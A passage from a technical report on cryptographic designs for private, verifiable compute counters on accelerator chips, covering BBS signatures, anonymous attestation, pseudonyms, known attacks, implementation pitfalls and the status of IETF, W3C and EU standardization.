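so (A/r, e·r) is a valid signature on the same fields under the public key W·r. The toy signature (90, 10) under the key 7 becomes (30, 30) under the key 21 if r = 3, because 30·(21 + 30) = 1530 ≡ 15, which is B. The operator can then show the disguised key, but it also has to prove that it knows the r connecting it to a listed key. Otherwise it could make up a key of its own.

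*Issuer-Hiding Anonymous Tokens and Credentials from Key-Randomizable Signatures* (Flamini, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme that also disguises the key and needs no special keys for the list. The simplest proofs of this type grow in proportion to the length of the list, but more elaborate methods slow the growth.

In the current IETF draft, the domain scalar is a hash that covers the signer's public key, and the verifier normally recomputes it. A chip that follows the draft would therefore reveal its key through the domain. To keep the key hidden, either the chips would need a variant that leaves it out of the hash, or the operator would have to hide the domain too and prove the header's contents some other way.

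For a compute counter, I would worry more about stolen keys than about any of these costs.

 

*Improved Issuer Hiding for BBS-based Anonymous Credentials* (Kaaniche, Kane and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which a user who colludes with one approved issuer can then pose as any issuer on the list, and nobody can tell which issuer cheated. An operator with an extracted chip key is in the same position as that user. The operator could sign 10,000 low readings with that one key, and each proof would show only that some approved chip had signed. Issuer hiding therefore brings back the main weakness of the shared key.

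Kaaniche and colleagues suggest adding to every proof a copy of the signer's public key, encrypted so that only a designated authority can read it. By decrypting these keys, the authority could tell if the fleet's proofs all came from one chip, but it would also learn which chips had reported.

### Certifying the chip's secret

In direct anonymous attestation, the chip holds the credential and the manufacturer issues it. Brickell, Camenisch and Chen designed it for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can report what software a computer is running (*Direct Anonymous Attestation*, 2004). *Direct Anonymous Attestation & TPM2.0* (Lehmann, 2016) explains that ordinary certificates would reveal the TPM's identity and make all its reports linkable.

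The chip joins the system once and can then sign any number of readings:

1. Join: the chip picks a secret scalar f and sends the manufacturer a commitment to it. The manufacturer checks that the chip is genuine and signs f without seeing it, using one key for the whole product line.
2. Sign: the chip proves in zero knowledge that it knows an f with the manufacturer's signature. It includes the reading in the hash that produces the challenge c, which ties the proof to that reading.

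The regulator needs only the manufacturer's public key, but it has to see everything that went into the hash, so this hides the chip but not the counter. To hide the counter too, the chip would put a commitment to it in the reading, as in the signed-commitment design, but without showing which chip signed. With the draft's BBS proof and one hidden field, f, the proof and commitment would take 352 bytes, compared with 416 for a BBS-signed reading with committed disclosure.

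The operator's server can store the manufacturer's signature, disguise it and compute every part of the proof that doesn't involve f. The chip contributes only one masked point and the response z(f) = k(f) + f·c. It must compute c itself from a hash that includes its own reading, or the server could get a valid proof for an invented reading.

### TPMs and Intel's EPID

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, adopted the 2004 scheme for TPMs. It used the RSA-based Camenisch–Lysyanskaya signature, whose long keys made it slow and hard to implement on a small chip. Later versions use pairings with either Camenisch–Lysyanskaya or BBS+ credentials. *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited* (Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann, 2016) reports that anonymous attestation was already in millions of chips.

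Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann found flaws in the security proofs of several schemes that rely on q-SDH, and proposed a corrected scheme that uses BBS+. In *One TPM to Bind Them All*, Camenisch, Chen and colleagues found that the TPM 2.0 interface made a valid security proof impossible. The interface also let the computer send the TPM a point and get back that point multiplied by the TPM's secret key, which weakens the scheme. Earlier fixes had made it possible for a dishonest TPM to hide information in its signatures. These flaws are a good reason to have a new metering protocol reviewed before it goes into hardware, although a flawed proof doesn't mean that anyone can forge a signature.

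Intel used a variant called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) in SGX, its trusted execution environment. EPID's main addition is better revocation. Each signature contains a point R and the product K = R·f, with a proof that f is the certified secret. This allows two kinds of revocation list:

- If someone has extracted and published f, the verifier puts f on a list. For each new signature, he multiplies R by every secret on the list and rejects the signature if any result equals K.
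- If a signature looks suspicious but nobody knows the f behind it, the list contains that signature's R₀ and K₀. Every later signer must prove that R₀·f is different from K₀, which is an inequality proof like the one for faulty firmware.

Both kinds of check take longer as the lists grow. If every reading had its own R, checking 10,000 readings against 100 published secrets would take a million multiplications, or about a minute at the speed of Sanders and Traoré's laptop. Xie and colleagues avoid checking every entry by sorting the hashes of revoked credentials, so that the holder only has to prove that her credential's hash falls between two neighbours on the list. This requires a general-purpose proof, and each presentation takes up to a second, so 10,000 could take nearly three hours on one machine.

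Intel has since moved SGX attestation on its servers to ordinary ECDSA signatures. Verifying an EPID signature from SGX depended on Intel's online service, but data centre operators wanted to verify signatures themselves, sometimes on networks without internet access. They also had little need to hide which processor had signed, because they owned all of them.

### Recognising a chip without naming it

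To catch an operator that submits one idle chip's reading 10,000 times, the regulator needs a pseudonym that stays the same when a chip reports twice but doesn't identify the chip. Brickell and colleagues included optional pseudonyms in 2004, and Kalos and Bernstein specify them for BBS in their draft on per-verifier linkability.

The signature covers an additional secret scalar n. The verifier chooses a context, which is a piece of text such as its own name, and everyone hashes the context to a point Q on the curve. The prover shows the pseudonym

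N = Q·n

and proves that n is the signed secret by using the same response for n in the signature proof and in the proof for N.

For example, suppose the context is "regulator X, period 12" and its point in the toy group is 14. A chip with n = 6 has the pseudonym 84, and a chip with n = 20 has 78. If the operator makes two proofs from the first chip's reading, both contain 84, though everything else in them differs. In period 13 the point is 31, so the first chip's pseudonym becomes 85. On a real curve, nobody can practically tell that the two pseudonyms belong to the same chip without knowing n.

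The pseudonym adds 48 bytes and the response for n adds 32, so a reading grows from 416 to 496 bytes. The regulator sorts the 10,000 pseudonyms and rejects the report if any two are equal.

In Kalos and Bernstein's procedure, the prover picks part of the secret n and the signer adds a random number, so n normally differs between signatures. In a compute counter, the chip should instead pick n once and sign it in every reading. Otherwise, the operator could ask one chip for several readings in the same period and present them as coming from several chips. The secret must also be random, because if n were a hash of the serial number, a regulator with a list of serial numbers could compute every chip's pseudonym.

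If the context includes the period, the regulator can detect repeats only within that period. If the context contains only the regulator's name, each chip keeps one pseudonym for years. A lasting pseudonym suits lifetime counters because the regulator can use it to match opening and closing readings, but it also reveals when chips join or leave the fleet. Regulators with different contexts still can't match chips across their records by pseudonym.

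Pseudonyms are less private in the long run than the BBS proof. A quantum computer could calculate n from one pseudonym and then link all the others. Kalos and Bernstein therefore allow several secrets, combined as n₀ + n₁z + n₂z² and so on, where z is another hash of the context. With as many secrets as contexts, even a quantum computer could not link the pseudonyms. A chip that reported every 28 days for five years would need 65 secrets, which would lengthen each proof by about two kilobytes.

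### Repeated readings and stolen keys

Even if chip-signed BBS readings include pseudonyms, an operator that has extracted a shared signing key can invent 10,000 values of n and sign a reading with each.

Anonymous attestation is much stronger when combined with a pseudonym for each period. The pseudonym is Q·f, where Q is fixed for the period and f is the chip's secret, and only the manufacturer can certify a new f. An operator that extracts one chip's f can forge that chip's reading, but any further forgeries for the same period would have the same pseudonym. Fixing Q also makes revocation faster. The regulator multiplies Q by each of the 100 published secrets once and looks for the results among the pseudonyms, which takes 100 multiplications instead of a million.

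| Arrangement | What the regulator learns about the chip | What one extracted key allows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key for a product line | The model | Any number of forged readings for that model |
| Separate, visible keys | Which chip signed | Forged readings for that chip |
| Separate keys with issuer hiding | The chip is on the list | Any number of forged readings |
| Anonymous attestation with a pseudonym per period | The model and whether the chip has already reported | One forged reading per period |

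### When the regulator has a registry

A regulator usually knows which company sent a proof, so these methods can only hide a chip among that company's other chips. If there is a complete registry of those chips, hiding which one signed protects very little. Separate, visible keys for each chip then seem the best choice, because they make repeats obvious and stolen keys easy to revoke.

Anonymity is more useful against other people who see the proofs. For example, a regulator might pass them to foreign governments, and a company might not want those governments to track its hardware between sites. Kalos and Bernstein describe a scheme for buyers of hazardous chemicals in which each vendor knows the buyer by a different pseudonym, but a public safety monitor receives the buyer's secret n and can add up all the purchases. A registry could likewise hold the chips' secrets and check that every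 registered chip had reported, while everyone else saw only pseudonyms.

Ordinary certificates could achieve something similar. Each chip would make a new ECDSA key every period, and the registry body would certify one such key per registered chip. The chip would use that key to sign a commitment to its counter, so the registry body would never see the count. The Trusted Computing Group's first design for TPMs used a similar intermediary, but everyone had to trust it completely, so the group turned to anonymous attestation. Within one country, people already have to trust the registry body to keep an honest list of chips, and having it issue 10,000 certificates a month requires little more trust. Rival states that can't agree on such a body have a better reason to use anonymous attestation, though they would still have to trust the manufacturer not to certify secrets for chips that don't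 exist.

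## What could let a false or forged proof pass

An operator that can't extract a chip's key from the hardware could try to calculate it. The operator holds every signature its chips have made, and each new one makes the calculation slightly easier. How much easier depends on a problem called q-SDH.

### The problem behind the signature

In the q-strong Diffie–Hellman problem, or q-SDH, an attacker receives a point G multiplied by successive powers of a secret x:

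G, xG, x²G, …, x^q·G

The attacker also gets BP2 and x·BP2 from the other group, and has to find any scalar c together with the point G·1/(x + c). The q-SDH assumption is that nobody can do this in practice.

In the toy group modulo 101, with G = 1, x = 7 and q = 3, the attacker would receive 1, 7, 49 and 40. One correct answer would be c = 10 with the point 6, because x + c = 17 and 6 is the inverse of 17. The chip did the same division, by SK + e, when it made the toy signature.

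The security proof shows that anyone who can forge BBS signatures can also solve q-SDH, where q is the number of valid signatures the forger is given. The solver has to produce these signatures without knowing the secret key x. It sets up the fixed points as multiples of (x + e₁)·(x + e₂)·…·(x + e_q), so that it can easily divide by any one of these factors. Expanding this product gives powers of x up to x^q, so the solver needs all the points on the list.

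### Why more signatures help an attacker

A longer list makes the secret x easier to find. In 2006, Cheon showed how to find x in about √(p/q) steps instead of √p if q divides p − 1.

Suppose an attacker in the toy group has xG and x^10·G and can only test guesses. The nonzero tenth powers modulo 101 take only ten values, so the attacker tests them against x^10·G and finds that x^10 is 65. Only ten numbers have this tenth power: 3, 7, 18, 42, 50, 51, 59, 83, 94 and 98. Testing those against xG gives x = 7, after at most 20 tests in total instead of 100. With a large prime, a standard shortcut reduces the number of tests in each search to roughly its square root.

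The curve BLS12-381 does not protect against this. *A Tale of BBS Credentials* (Tessaro, 2026) lists the factors of p − 1, which include 2^32 and many small primes, so an attacker can find a suitable divisor close to almost any number of signatures.

A chip gives out signatures rather than powers of its key, but the operator can sometimes convert one into the other. Suppose a chip signs the same record twice with different values of e. The operator computes

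G′ = (A₁ − A₂) / (e₂ − e₁)

SK·G′ = A₂ − G′·e₁

The toy signature has e₁ = 10 and A₁ = 90. If the chip signs the same record again with e₂ = 20, it gets A₂ = 23. Then G′ = (90 − 23)/(20 − 10) = 67/10, which is 37 modulo 101, and SK·G′ = 23 − 10·37 ≡ 57. This matches 7·37, since the toy secret key is 7. More signatures on the same record give higher powers of SK.

The IETF draft on BBS blocks this trick by hashing the record to compute e, so a chip that signs the same record again produces the same signature. BBS+ also seemed immune because each signature includes a new random scalar. Cryptographers could therefore hope that both were harder to break than q-SDH.

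In 2025, Chairattana-Apirom and Tessaro presented an attack on BBS and BBS+. According to Tessaro's summary, it uses 2d + 2 signatures on different records, where d divides p − 1, and recovers the secret key in about √(p/q) point multiplications. More generally, they proved that any method of solving q-SDH, including one not yet discovered, would break BBS and BBS+.

The attacker needs the signatures themselves, which a regulator who receives only proofs doesn't have. If a whole product line shares a key, each operator still has only the signatures from its own chips, so several operators would have to pool theirs to get the full benefit.

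### How much the security proofs guarantee

These attacks show that BBS is no stronger than q-SDH. The 2023 proof by Tessaro and Zhu left open the possibility that BBS was weaker, because it showed only that a forger's chance of success is at most about q times the chance of solving q-SDH with similar effort.

The factor q comes from a guess in the security proof. A forged signature might reuse the value e from one of the chip's real signatures. Such a forgery yields a q-SDH solution only if the reused signature was guessed in advance, and that guess is right one time in q. Tessaro and Zhu avoided the guess only in the algebraic group model, which assumes that an attacker can make new points only by combining points it has already received.

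For BLS12-381, Tessaro gives a security level of 80 bits with the factor q and 104 bits without it, where n bits means that an attack takes about 2^n steps. These figures are for a key that has been used for about 2^48 signatures. The difference was awkward because the standard had just replaced BBS+ with BBS. In 2011, Schäge had published a proof without the extra factor for what is essentially BBS+, but Tessaro says the community had missed it.

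Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues closed the gap in 2026 for keys that sign each record at most once. Their proof is tight, losing only a small constant factor. It chooses some values of e so that a forger who reuses one reveals a q-SDH solution. Tessaro and Zhu could do this for only one of the q signatures, while the new proof does it for more than a third of them.

To choose e for a record, the proof adds a number that depends on the record to a secret random polynomial. If the result is zero at exactly one input, that input becomes e and serves as a trap. Otherwise, e comes from a list of random values prepared earlier. The forger can't distinguish the two kinds, so it picks a trap with probability at least about 37%, however many signatures it has seen. However, the proof must start from a list of about 10q powers instead of q.

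This method fails if the chip signs one record many times with different values of e. Each value can be a trap for only one record, so if the forger asks for q signatures on the same random record, on average at most one of them can contain a trap. Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues prove that the loss is unavoidable for a broad class of proofs, including all existing ones for BBS. Running the forger r times could recover at most a factor of about r². This limits what cryptographers can prove, but does not in itself give an attacker a way to forge anything.

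Compute-counter readings fall into the favourable case because each one contains a period number and a chip identifier, so no two readings are the same, even if many chips share a key. If the operator asks for the same reading twice, a chip that follows the draft returns the same signature. A manufacturer that replaced the hash with a random e would lose the tight guarantee and expose the chip to the subtraction trick.

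### What this means for a fleet

An attacker that uses no special features of the curve and performs t steps solves q-SDH with probability at most about qt²/p. This bound reaches 1 at t = √(p/q), so a successful attack needs about that many steps. The extra factor of q from the 2023 proof lowers the guarantee to (√p)/q steps.

The following figures are arithmetic from these bounds, for five years of readings and p ≈ 2^255:

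| Arrangement | Signatures under one key | Steps, tight proof | Steps, 2023 proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip signs every 28 days | 2^6 | 2^124 | 2^121 |
| One chip signs every minute | 2^21 | 2^117 | 2^106 |
| A million chips share a key and sign every 28 days | 2^26 | 2^114 | 2^101 |
| A million chips share a key and sign every minute | 2^41 | 2^107 | 2^86 |

The constants in the new proof would subtract about two more bits when q is large.

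An attacker could also ignore the signatures and attack the curve. The pairing turns the search for SK into a discrete logarithm problem in the third group, where some methods are faster than a generic search. Tessaro says that this limits BLS12-381 to 120 bits of security, however few signatures the chip makes. The draft's estimates are 117 and 126. The signatures therefore make little difference for a single chip, even one that signs every minute, but if a million chips share a key and sign every minute, using the signatures is easier than attacking the curve.

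Even 2^107 steps is out of reach, since a billion machines each doing a billion point multiplications a second would need about five million years. A designer who wanted a larger margin could have the chips sign less often or share each key among fewer chips.

The tight proof considers only one signer, so it doesn't cover chips with separate keys. An operator with 10,000 chips could extract some keys and use what it learned to attack the others. Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues point out that an earlier result rules out tight proofs for this situation. A simpler argument, based on guessing which chip the attacker will forge, still works but weakens the bound by a factor equal to the number of chips. By that argument, attacking a million chips with separate keys that sign every minute also takes 2^107 steps, but the attacker would gain only one chip's key, not the key to the whole product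 line.

### Mistakes in the software

A programming error seems a much more likely way for a false proof to pass. Four kinds of mistake deserve particular attention.

**An incomplete challenge hash.** When a hash supplies the challenge in a sigma protocol, it binds the prover only to the values hashed. If a programmer leaves out T3, the point that ties the commitment C to the signed counter, the verifier still computes T3 but doesn't use the result, so the operator can put any number into C. In the toy example, a commitment to 8 would pass even though the chip signed 9.

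Kalos and Bernstein require the hash to cover the disclosed fields and their positions, the three points of the signature proof, T1, T2, the domain, every commitment with its position and its own T3, and the presentation header. The hash must also cover the number of disclosed fields, the number of commitments and the length of the presentation header, so that two different inputs can't produce the same string of bytes. The range proof has a separate hash, which their draft doesn't specify. That hash should cover at least C and the limit.

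**A missing subgroup check could let a false or forged proof pass.** BBS uses only the points in a subgroup of prime order p on its curve. The full curve has other points, including some of very small order. For example, three copies of the point (0, 2) on BLS12-381 sum to zero. If R is such a point, R·c is zero whenever the challenge c is a multiple of three.

An operator could use this to report one idle chip several times. Suppose the regulator detects repeats with the pseudonym N, as described earlier, but doesn't check that N is in the subgroup. The operator submits N, N + R and N + 2R as pseudonyms for three different chips. The two altered pseudonyms pass whenever c is a multiple of three, so the operator makes new proofs until that happens, which takes about three attempts on average. Points of other small orders would allow more copies.

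Looker and colleagues require the verifier to check that every point in a proof and every public key lies in the right subgroup. One way is to multiply the point by p and check that the result is zero, though faster methods exist. Pseudonyms and commitments also need this check. Some libraries perform it automatically when they decode a point, so developers need to find out whether theirs does. The regulator can store the results for the 10,000 public keys, but has to check the points in each new proof.

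**Repeated random numbers.** In the toy proof, the operator used the mask 30 and the challenge 6, and sent the response 84 for the counter. If the operator used the same mask in another proof with the challenge 7, the response would be 93. The regulator could subtract one response from the other, divide by the difference between the challenges, and get the counter, 9. If the operator also reused the other masks, the regulator could calculate e, r1 and r3 in the same way, then use them to calculate the signature.

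Someone who obtained a chip's counter reading and its signature could use them to make new proofs with a valid nonce. If the signed record doesn't include the company's name, a dishonest competitor could submit the reading as its own.

Looker and colleagues require every proof to use new random numbers from a cryptographically secure generator. An operator should be particularly careful when restoring a server from a saved image, because the restored generator could repeat its earlier output. Kalos and Bernstein's proof function also returns the random scalars inside the commitments. The operator needs these scalars for the range proof, but Kalos and Bernstein warn that the scalars must never reach the verifier.

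**A range proof about the wrong number.** The operator could send a valid signature proof for a busy chip with a valid range proof about an unrelated small number. Kalos and Bernstein's shared response prevents this if the verifier checks the range proof against the same commitment as the signature proof, or against the sum of such commitments. This is easy to get wrong if the two checks come from different software packages.

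The verifier must also check which field the commitment holds. The reporting period in the example is a signed integer, just like the counter. If the operator committed to the period number, 12, in all 10,000 readings, the total would be 120,000 units instead of 9.68×10^12. Every equation would hold and the range proof would succeed. The proof includes the position of the committed field, but the cryptography doesn't check that this is the position the regulator meant, so the verifier's software must reject any position other than the counter's.

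Testing with valid proofs won't reveal a missing subgroup or position check, because valid proofs pass with or without the check. The regulator's tests should include deliberately invalid proofs. It would also help to run every report through two independently written verifiers and investigate any disagreement.

### Forgery with a quantum computer

An attacker with a powerful enough quantum computer could calculate a chip's secret key from its public key and use it to forge readings. The attacker wouldn't need any signatures to do this, so signing less often wouldn't help.

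Old proofs would still hide the counters. But the signatures don't hide their records in the same way, so the operator would still have to protect its stored readings.

Pedersen commitments would also still hide the counters, but would no longer bind the prover to their values. This matters if a regulator keeps each period's commitment and later asks for the total over several periods. The regulator should get any range proofs it might need while the commitments are still binding.

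Old proofs would also lose value as evidence. Suppose an inspector in 2045 accuses a company of having broken a limit in 2028 and produces a proof about that year's readings. The company could reply that someone had recently forged the proof with a quantum computer and backdated it. A trusted record of when the regulator received the proof would settle the dispute, for example a timestamp protected by a signature that quantum computers can't forge.

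The main candidates to replace BBS use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on how hard it is to find short vectors that satisfy a set of equations, and nobody knows an efficient quantum method for finding them. ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature in recent versions of Caliptra, is also lattice-based, but it has no proof of possession as compact as the one for BBS.

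Lattice-based anonymous credentials are much larger than BBS proofs. *Practical Post-Quantum Signatures for Privacy* (Argo, Güneysu and colleagues, 2024) reported credentials of just under 80 kilobytes, compared with 336 bytes for the BBS proof of a reading. Newer designs may be smaller. At 80 kilobytes each, proofs for 10,000 chips would take about 800 megabytes, which is inconvenient but not prohibitive for a monthly report.

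With lattice commitments, adding the readings might be harder than sending them. The random number inside each commitment has to stay small, but these numbers add up when 10,000 commitments are summed. The designer would have to choose larger parameters to leave room for this growth. Pedersen commitments avoid this problem because their random scalars wrap around modulo p.

For a system that starts soon, BBS still seems reasonable if the main concern is keeping counters secret for decades. The regulator would need a plan to replace the signing keys and commitments before quantum computers became a threat. Replacing them would be difficult if the chips had BBS built into fixed hardware, and easier if a service reissued the readings.

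### A false count with a valid signature

Even a perfect proof shows only that the chip's key signed a number that meets the stated condition. The meter may still have counted wrong. If a firmware bug made the meters miss every second operation, a fleet that performed 1.9×10^25 operations would report about 9.5×10^24. The signatures and the proof that the reported total was below 10^25 would all be valid.

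An operator could achieve the same result deliberately by finding a type of instruction that the meter doesn't count, or by damaging the connection between the arithmetic units and the counter. Both attacks happen before the signing step, so they require no cryptographic skill and a stronger signature scheme would not prevent them.

Inspectors therefore need to test the meter separately, which they could do by running a calculation with a known number of operations. Multiplying two square matrices with 10,000 rows takes about 2×10^12 operations, or two units, so 1,000 such multiplications should raise the counter by 2,000 and take five seconds at the example's speed. If the chip could sign a reading before and after the test, the operator could commit to both readings, subtract the first commitment from the second, and open only the difference. The inspectors would learn whether the meter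 had counted correctly without seeing the chip's lifetime total.

Such a test would catch most accidental errors, but a rigged meter might detect the test and count correctly only while it ran. Volkswagen's diesel cars did much the same during emissions tests. Inspectors could make this harder by disguising the test as ordinary training work and by comparing the chip's power use during the test with its power use in normal operation.

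## Where standardization stands

No organization has published a finished standard for BBS. The specification by Looker and colleagues is a draft of the Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG), where cryptographers examine algorithms that internet protocols might use. The CFRG belongs to the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), which works alongside the IETF. *Crypto Forum Research Group Research Group Status* (July 2026), by the group's chairs, Sullivan, Melnikov and Smyshlyaev, explains that the IRTF does research, not standards development, although it can publish Informational and Experimental documents as RFCs, the numbered documents that define most internet protocols. Looker and colleagues intend their draft to become an Informational RFC, which would give developers a permanent text but would not make BBS an IETF standard.

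An algorithm published in an Informational RFC can still be widely adopted. The CFRG published the key exchange X25519 and the signature scheme EdDSA in Informational RFCs, and the IETF then used both in TLS 1.3, which secures most websites. NIST approved EdDSA in 2023, six years after its RFC.

### From the first proposal to version 10

The draft began at the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. In May 2022, Tobias Looker asked to present it at the IETF meeting that directs new security proposals to a suitable group. Nir (2022) replied on the mailing list that BBS was "just an algorithm" and belonged in the CFRG, whereas the IETF would handle a draft on using BBS in a particular protocol.

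Looker and colleagues submitted the BBS draft as individuals in July 2022, and it had become a CFRG draft by September. It reached version 07 in September 2024, according to the IETF's *I-D Action* (2024), and version 09 by July 2025. Version 10, dated 8 January 2026, is 120 pages long.

An Internet-Draft expires after about six months unless its authors post a new version, and version 10 of the core BBS draft reached its expiry date on 12 July 2026. Work on a draft can continue after it expires. Version 02 of the Blind BBS draft had expired by March 2026, and Kalos and Bernstein posted version 03 in June. Ten days after the core draft's expiry date, Sullivan and colleagues still listed it as active and unchanged. Searches turned up no later official status and no version 11, last call or RFC.

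The CFRG still has to hold a last call for objections to the draft, the IRTF and IETF steering groups have to review it, and the RFC Editor has to prepare it for publication. In July 2026, five other CFRG drafts were in last call.

The core draft has taken longer than its authors hoped. In W3C's *Data Integrity meeting summary for 2025-03-14* (2025), Greg Bernstein, who works on the related drafts, reported that the CFRG's panel of expert reviewers had examined the core draft, and that the authors had answered the panel's questions and were trying to get a last call. Ten months later, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Data Integrity 2026-01-16* (2026), Manu Sporny complained that the work was "taking forever" and asked for timelines. In July 2026, in *BBS Core, Pseudonyms & Blind BBS*, Bernstein, Kalos and colleagues (2026) were still asking whether to request another panel review. The only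 pending changes they listed for the core draft were small ones to make it easier to implement, so the delay does not seem to come from a known flaw in the cryptography.

### The related drafts

The core draft covers signing a record and revealing some of its fields. A private compute counter also needs functions from other drafts:

| Draft | What it adds | Status in mid-2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
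| *The BBS Signature Scheme* | Signatures and selective disclosure | CFRG draft, version 10 | Last call and publication |
| *Blind BBS Signatures* | Signatures on hidden fields, committed disclosure | CFRG draft, version 03, 26 June | Device binding, complete test vectors |
| *BBS per Verifier Linkability* | Pseudonyms | CFRG draft, version 03, 29 June | Committed disclosure |
| *JSON Web Proof* and *JSON Proof Algorithms* | A file format for signed records and proofs | Drafts of an IETF working group, version 13, March | Range proofs |
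| *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* | Range, equality and device-binding proofs | Individual draft, 30 June, revised in July | Device-binding method, byte formats, analysis of unhashed fields |

The two BBS extensions became CFRG drafts in January 2025 (Bernstein, 2025). Kalos and Bernstein leave range proofs out of the Blind BBS draft so that other documents can add them. Bernstein and colleagues may merge the pseudonym draft into the Blind BBS draft, since pseudonyms could use the same commitments.

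Bormann intends his modular draft to become an IETF standard, but no working group had adopted it when he posted it. The agenda for the July meeting of JOSE, the working group responsible for JSON Web Proofs, includes slides on his draft (IETF, 2026).

His draft can't become an RFC until the documents it depends on are published, including the core BBS draft, Blind BBS and JSON Web Proofs. It also relies on the abandoned draft by Yun and colleagues for the range proof, so somebody will have to move that construction into an active draft.

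A chip manufacturer is less exposed to these changes than a software developer, because the chip only signs. If the CFRG changes the proof format, the operator and the regulator can update their software and keep using old signatures. But the signature itself has changed before, when version 03 dropped the scalar s.

The signature also depends on the procedure's identifier, which everyone hashes to derive the fixed points. Bormann's format has its own identifier, so a reading that the chip signed with the standard one would fail his check even if every field were the same. Until the drafts stop changing, a manufacturer would be wise to put the signing procedure in firmware that it can update, or to leave BBS signing to a reissuing service.

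### Proving which device holds a credential

Much of the unfinished work concerns device binding, which stops someone from copying a credential to another phone. The phone keeps a private key in secure hardware, and every presentation of the credential includes evidence that the phone used this key.

Bormann's version uses an ordinary ECDSA key on the curve P-256, which many phones already support. Each of the public key's two coordinates can be up to 256 bits long, too long for one BBS scalar, so the issuer splits the key into four 128-bit numbers and signs them as the first four fields. For each presentation, the phone signs the verifier's nonce and name, and the holder proves in zero knowledge that the signature is valid under the hidden key. Bormann leaves the method for this proof to another draft. Bernstein and colleagues name a candidate, and the CFRG's July agenda included a talk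 on it by Shai Levin and Anja Lehmann.

Bernstein and colleagues also plan to add a simpler kind of device binding to the Blind BBS draft, for hardware that can make Schnorr signatures on the BBS curve. The device makes a complete signature of its own, which the holder then disguises. Treating the device's secret as one more hidden field would not work, because the challenge in a BBS proof is a hash that depends on the masks for all the hidden fields, and the hardware reveals nothing about its mask before it signs.

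In the toy group modulo 101, suppose the fixed point is 6 and the device's secret is 9, so its public key is 6·9 = 54. The holder adds 6·5 = 30 to get the disguised key 84, whose secret is 14. The device uses the mask 20, which gives the point 6·20 ≡ 19. The challenge is 6, so the device responds with 20 + 9·6 = 74. The holder adds 5·6 to this response and gets 104 ≡ 3. The verifier uses the disguised key to check that 6·3 = 18 matches 19 + 84·6 = 523 ≡ 18. A separate part of the BBS proof shows that the disguised key comes from one that the issuer signed.

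This works only if the holder can adapt the signature to the new key, and the existing RFC for Schnorr proofs prevents that. Bernstein and colleagues must also decide which hash function the hardware uses, whether one credential may have several device keys, and whether the response adds or subtracts the secret.

For a compute counter, device binding matters most in anonymous attestation, where the chip holds a certified secret and signs its own readings. A standard for Schnorr keys in secure hardware could supply much of that design. Such a standard wouldn't help a chip that issues BBS signatures, because device binding protects the holder's key, not the issuer's.

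### The debate over the EU wallet

The largest prospective deployment of BBS is in the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app that every member state must offer by the end of 2026. The EU regulation behind it calls for techniques that prevent services from linking a user's transactions when identification isn't needed.

The European Commission's original technical plan for its identity wallet used salted hashes and ordinary signatures, as mobile driving licences do. Such a wallet can stop two shops from matching their records by fetching many copies of a credential, each with its own signature, and using each copy once. But a shop and the issuer can still match their records, because the issuer has seen every signature. In June 2024, a group of cryptographers that included Jan Camenisch, Anja Lehmann, Anna Lysyanskaya and Stefano Tessaro published a critique of the plan. They recommended anonymous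 credentials, with BBS as a leading candidate, because these credentials protect the user even if the issuer and the shop cooperate.

One objection is that BBS needs an unapproved curve. The list of agreed algorithms that European certification bodies use has traditionally covered ordinary curves but not pairing-friendly ones such as BLS12-381. The CFRG's draft on pairing-friendly curves is also unfinished. IETF slides from November 2024 list it as expired, though it was back on the agenda in July 2026.

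Supporters can reply that BLS12-381 already protects large sums of money on the Ethereum blockchain, so attackers have had a strong incentive to break it. A variant called BBS# avoids the curve. According to W3C's March 2025 meeting summary, though, Bernstein put BBS# among the schemes for cases where the issuer also verifies the proofs. For a compute counter, this would let a regulator forge the evidence, as secret-key schemes do.

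Another objection is that secure hardware in phones can't compute BBS signatures or proofs. The main reply is device binding with ECDSA, in which the phone's hardware signs as it does now and ordinary software does the BBS computation. The issuer is a government server, which can run new software fairly easily, although the issuer's key also needs certified hardware. This reply is much weaker for compute counters because the accelerator itself is the issuer and would have to compute BBS signatures. If the EU adopted BBS, phones and government servers might gain support for it while accelerators did not.

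Critics also raise the threat from quantum computers. Supporters can reply that ECDSA is just as vulnerable to forgery, and that past BBS presentations would stay private. This is convincing on privacy but less so as a case for making BBS a long-term standard, because only ECDSA has an approved post-quantum replacement. Post-quantum anonymous credentials were discussed on the IETF's CFRG mailing list in 2026, but that work is at an earlier stage.

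The debate has had some effect. The Commission's wallet experts are working on TS-14, a specification for zero-knowledge proofs from signatures such as BBS. Bernstein and colleagues report that TS-14 already uses committed disclosure and lists device binding, range proofs, pseudonyms and revocation as extensions. They describe BBS as under consideration for the wallet, so the EU has not committed to it. At the CFRG's July meeting, abhi shelat presented Longfellow, a competing approach that proves statements about ordinary signatures.

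### W3C, ETSI, ISO and NIST

*Data Integrity BBS Cryptosuites v1.0* (Bernstein and Sporny, 2024) describes the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) own format for BBS credentials. Software first converts the credential into a list of short text statements. The issuer then signs each optional statement as a separate BBS field, using the standard interface, which hashes it. The counter would be part of a hashed statement, so this format is unsuitable for efficient range proofs. In March 2024 the document was a Working Draft intended to become a W3C standard. W3C completed the equivalent documents for ECDSA and EdDSA in May 2025, but not the one for BBS.

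ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, is writing TS 119 476-2, a specification for zero-knowledge proofs in the EU wallet. Bernstein and colleagues hope it will refer to the IETF drafts instead of defining BBS again. If ETSI defined its own version, even a small difference in the hashing could make it incompatible with the IETF version.

In 2013, ISO standardized several anonymous signature schemes in ISO/IEC 20008-2, including forms of direct anonymous attestation. Unlike BBS, these schemes don't let the holder of a record with many fields selectively disclose those fields. ISO has also considered a standard for anonymous credentials with attributes, ISO/IEC 24843, which could eventually cover BBS.

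NIST studies anonymous credentials in its project on privacy-enhancing cryptography, but seems unlikely to approve BBS soon. Its November 2024 draft plan for moving to post-quantum cryptography would disallow even ECDSA and RSA after 2035, so NIST has little reason to approve another signature that a quantum computer could forge.

### What a counter profile would have to define

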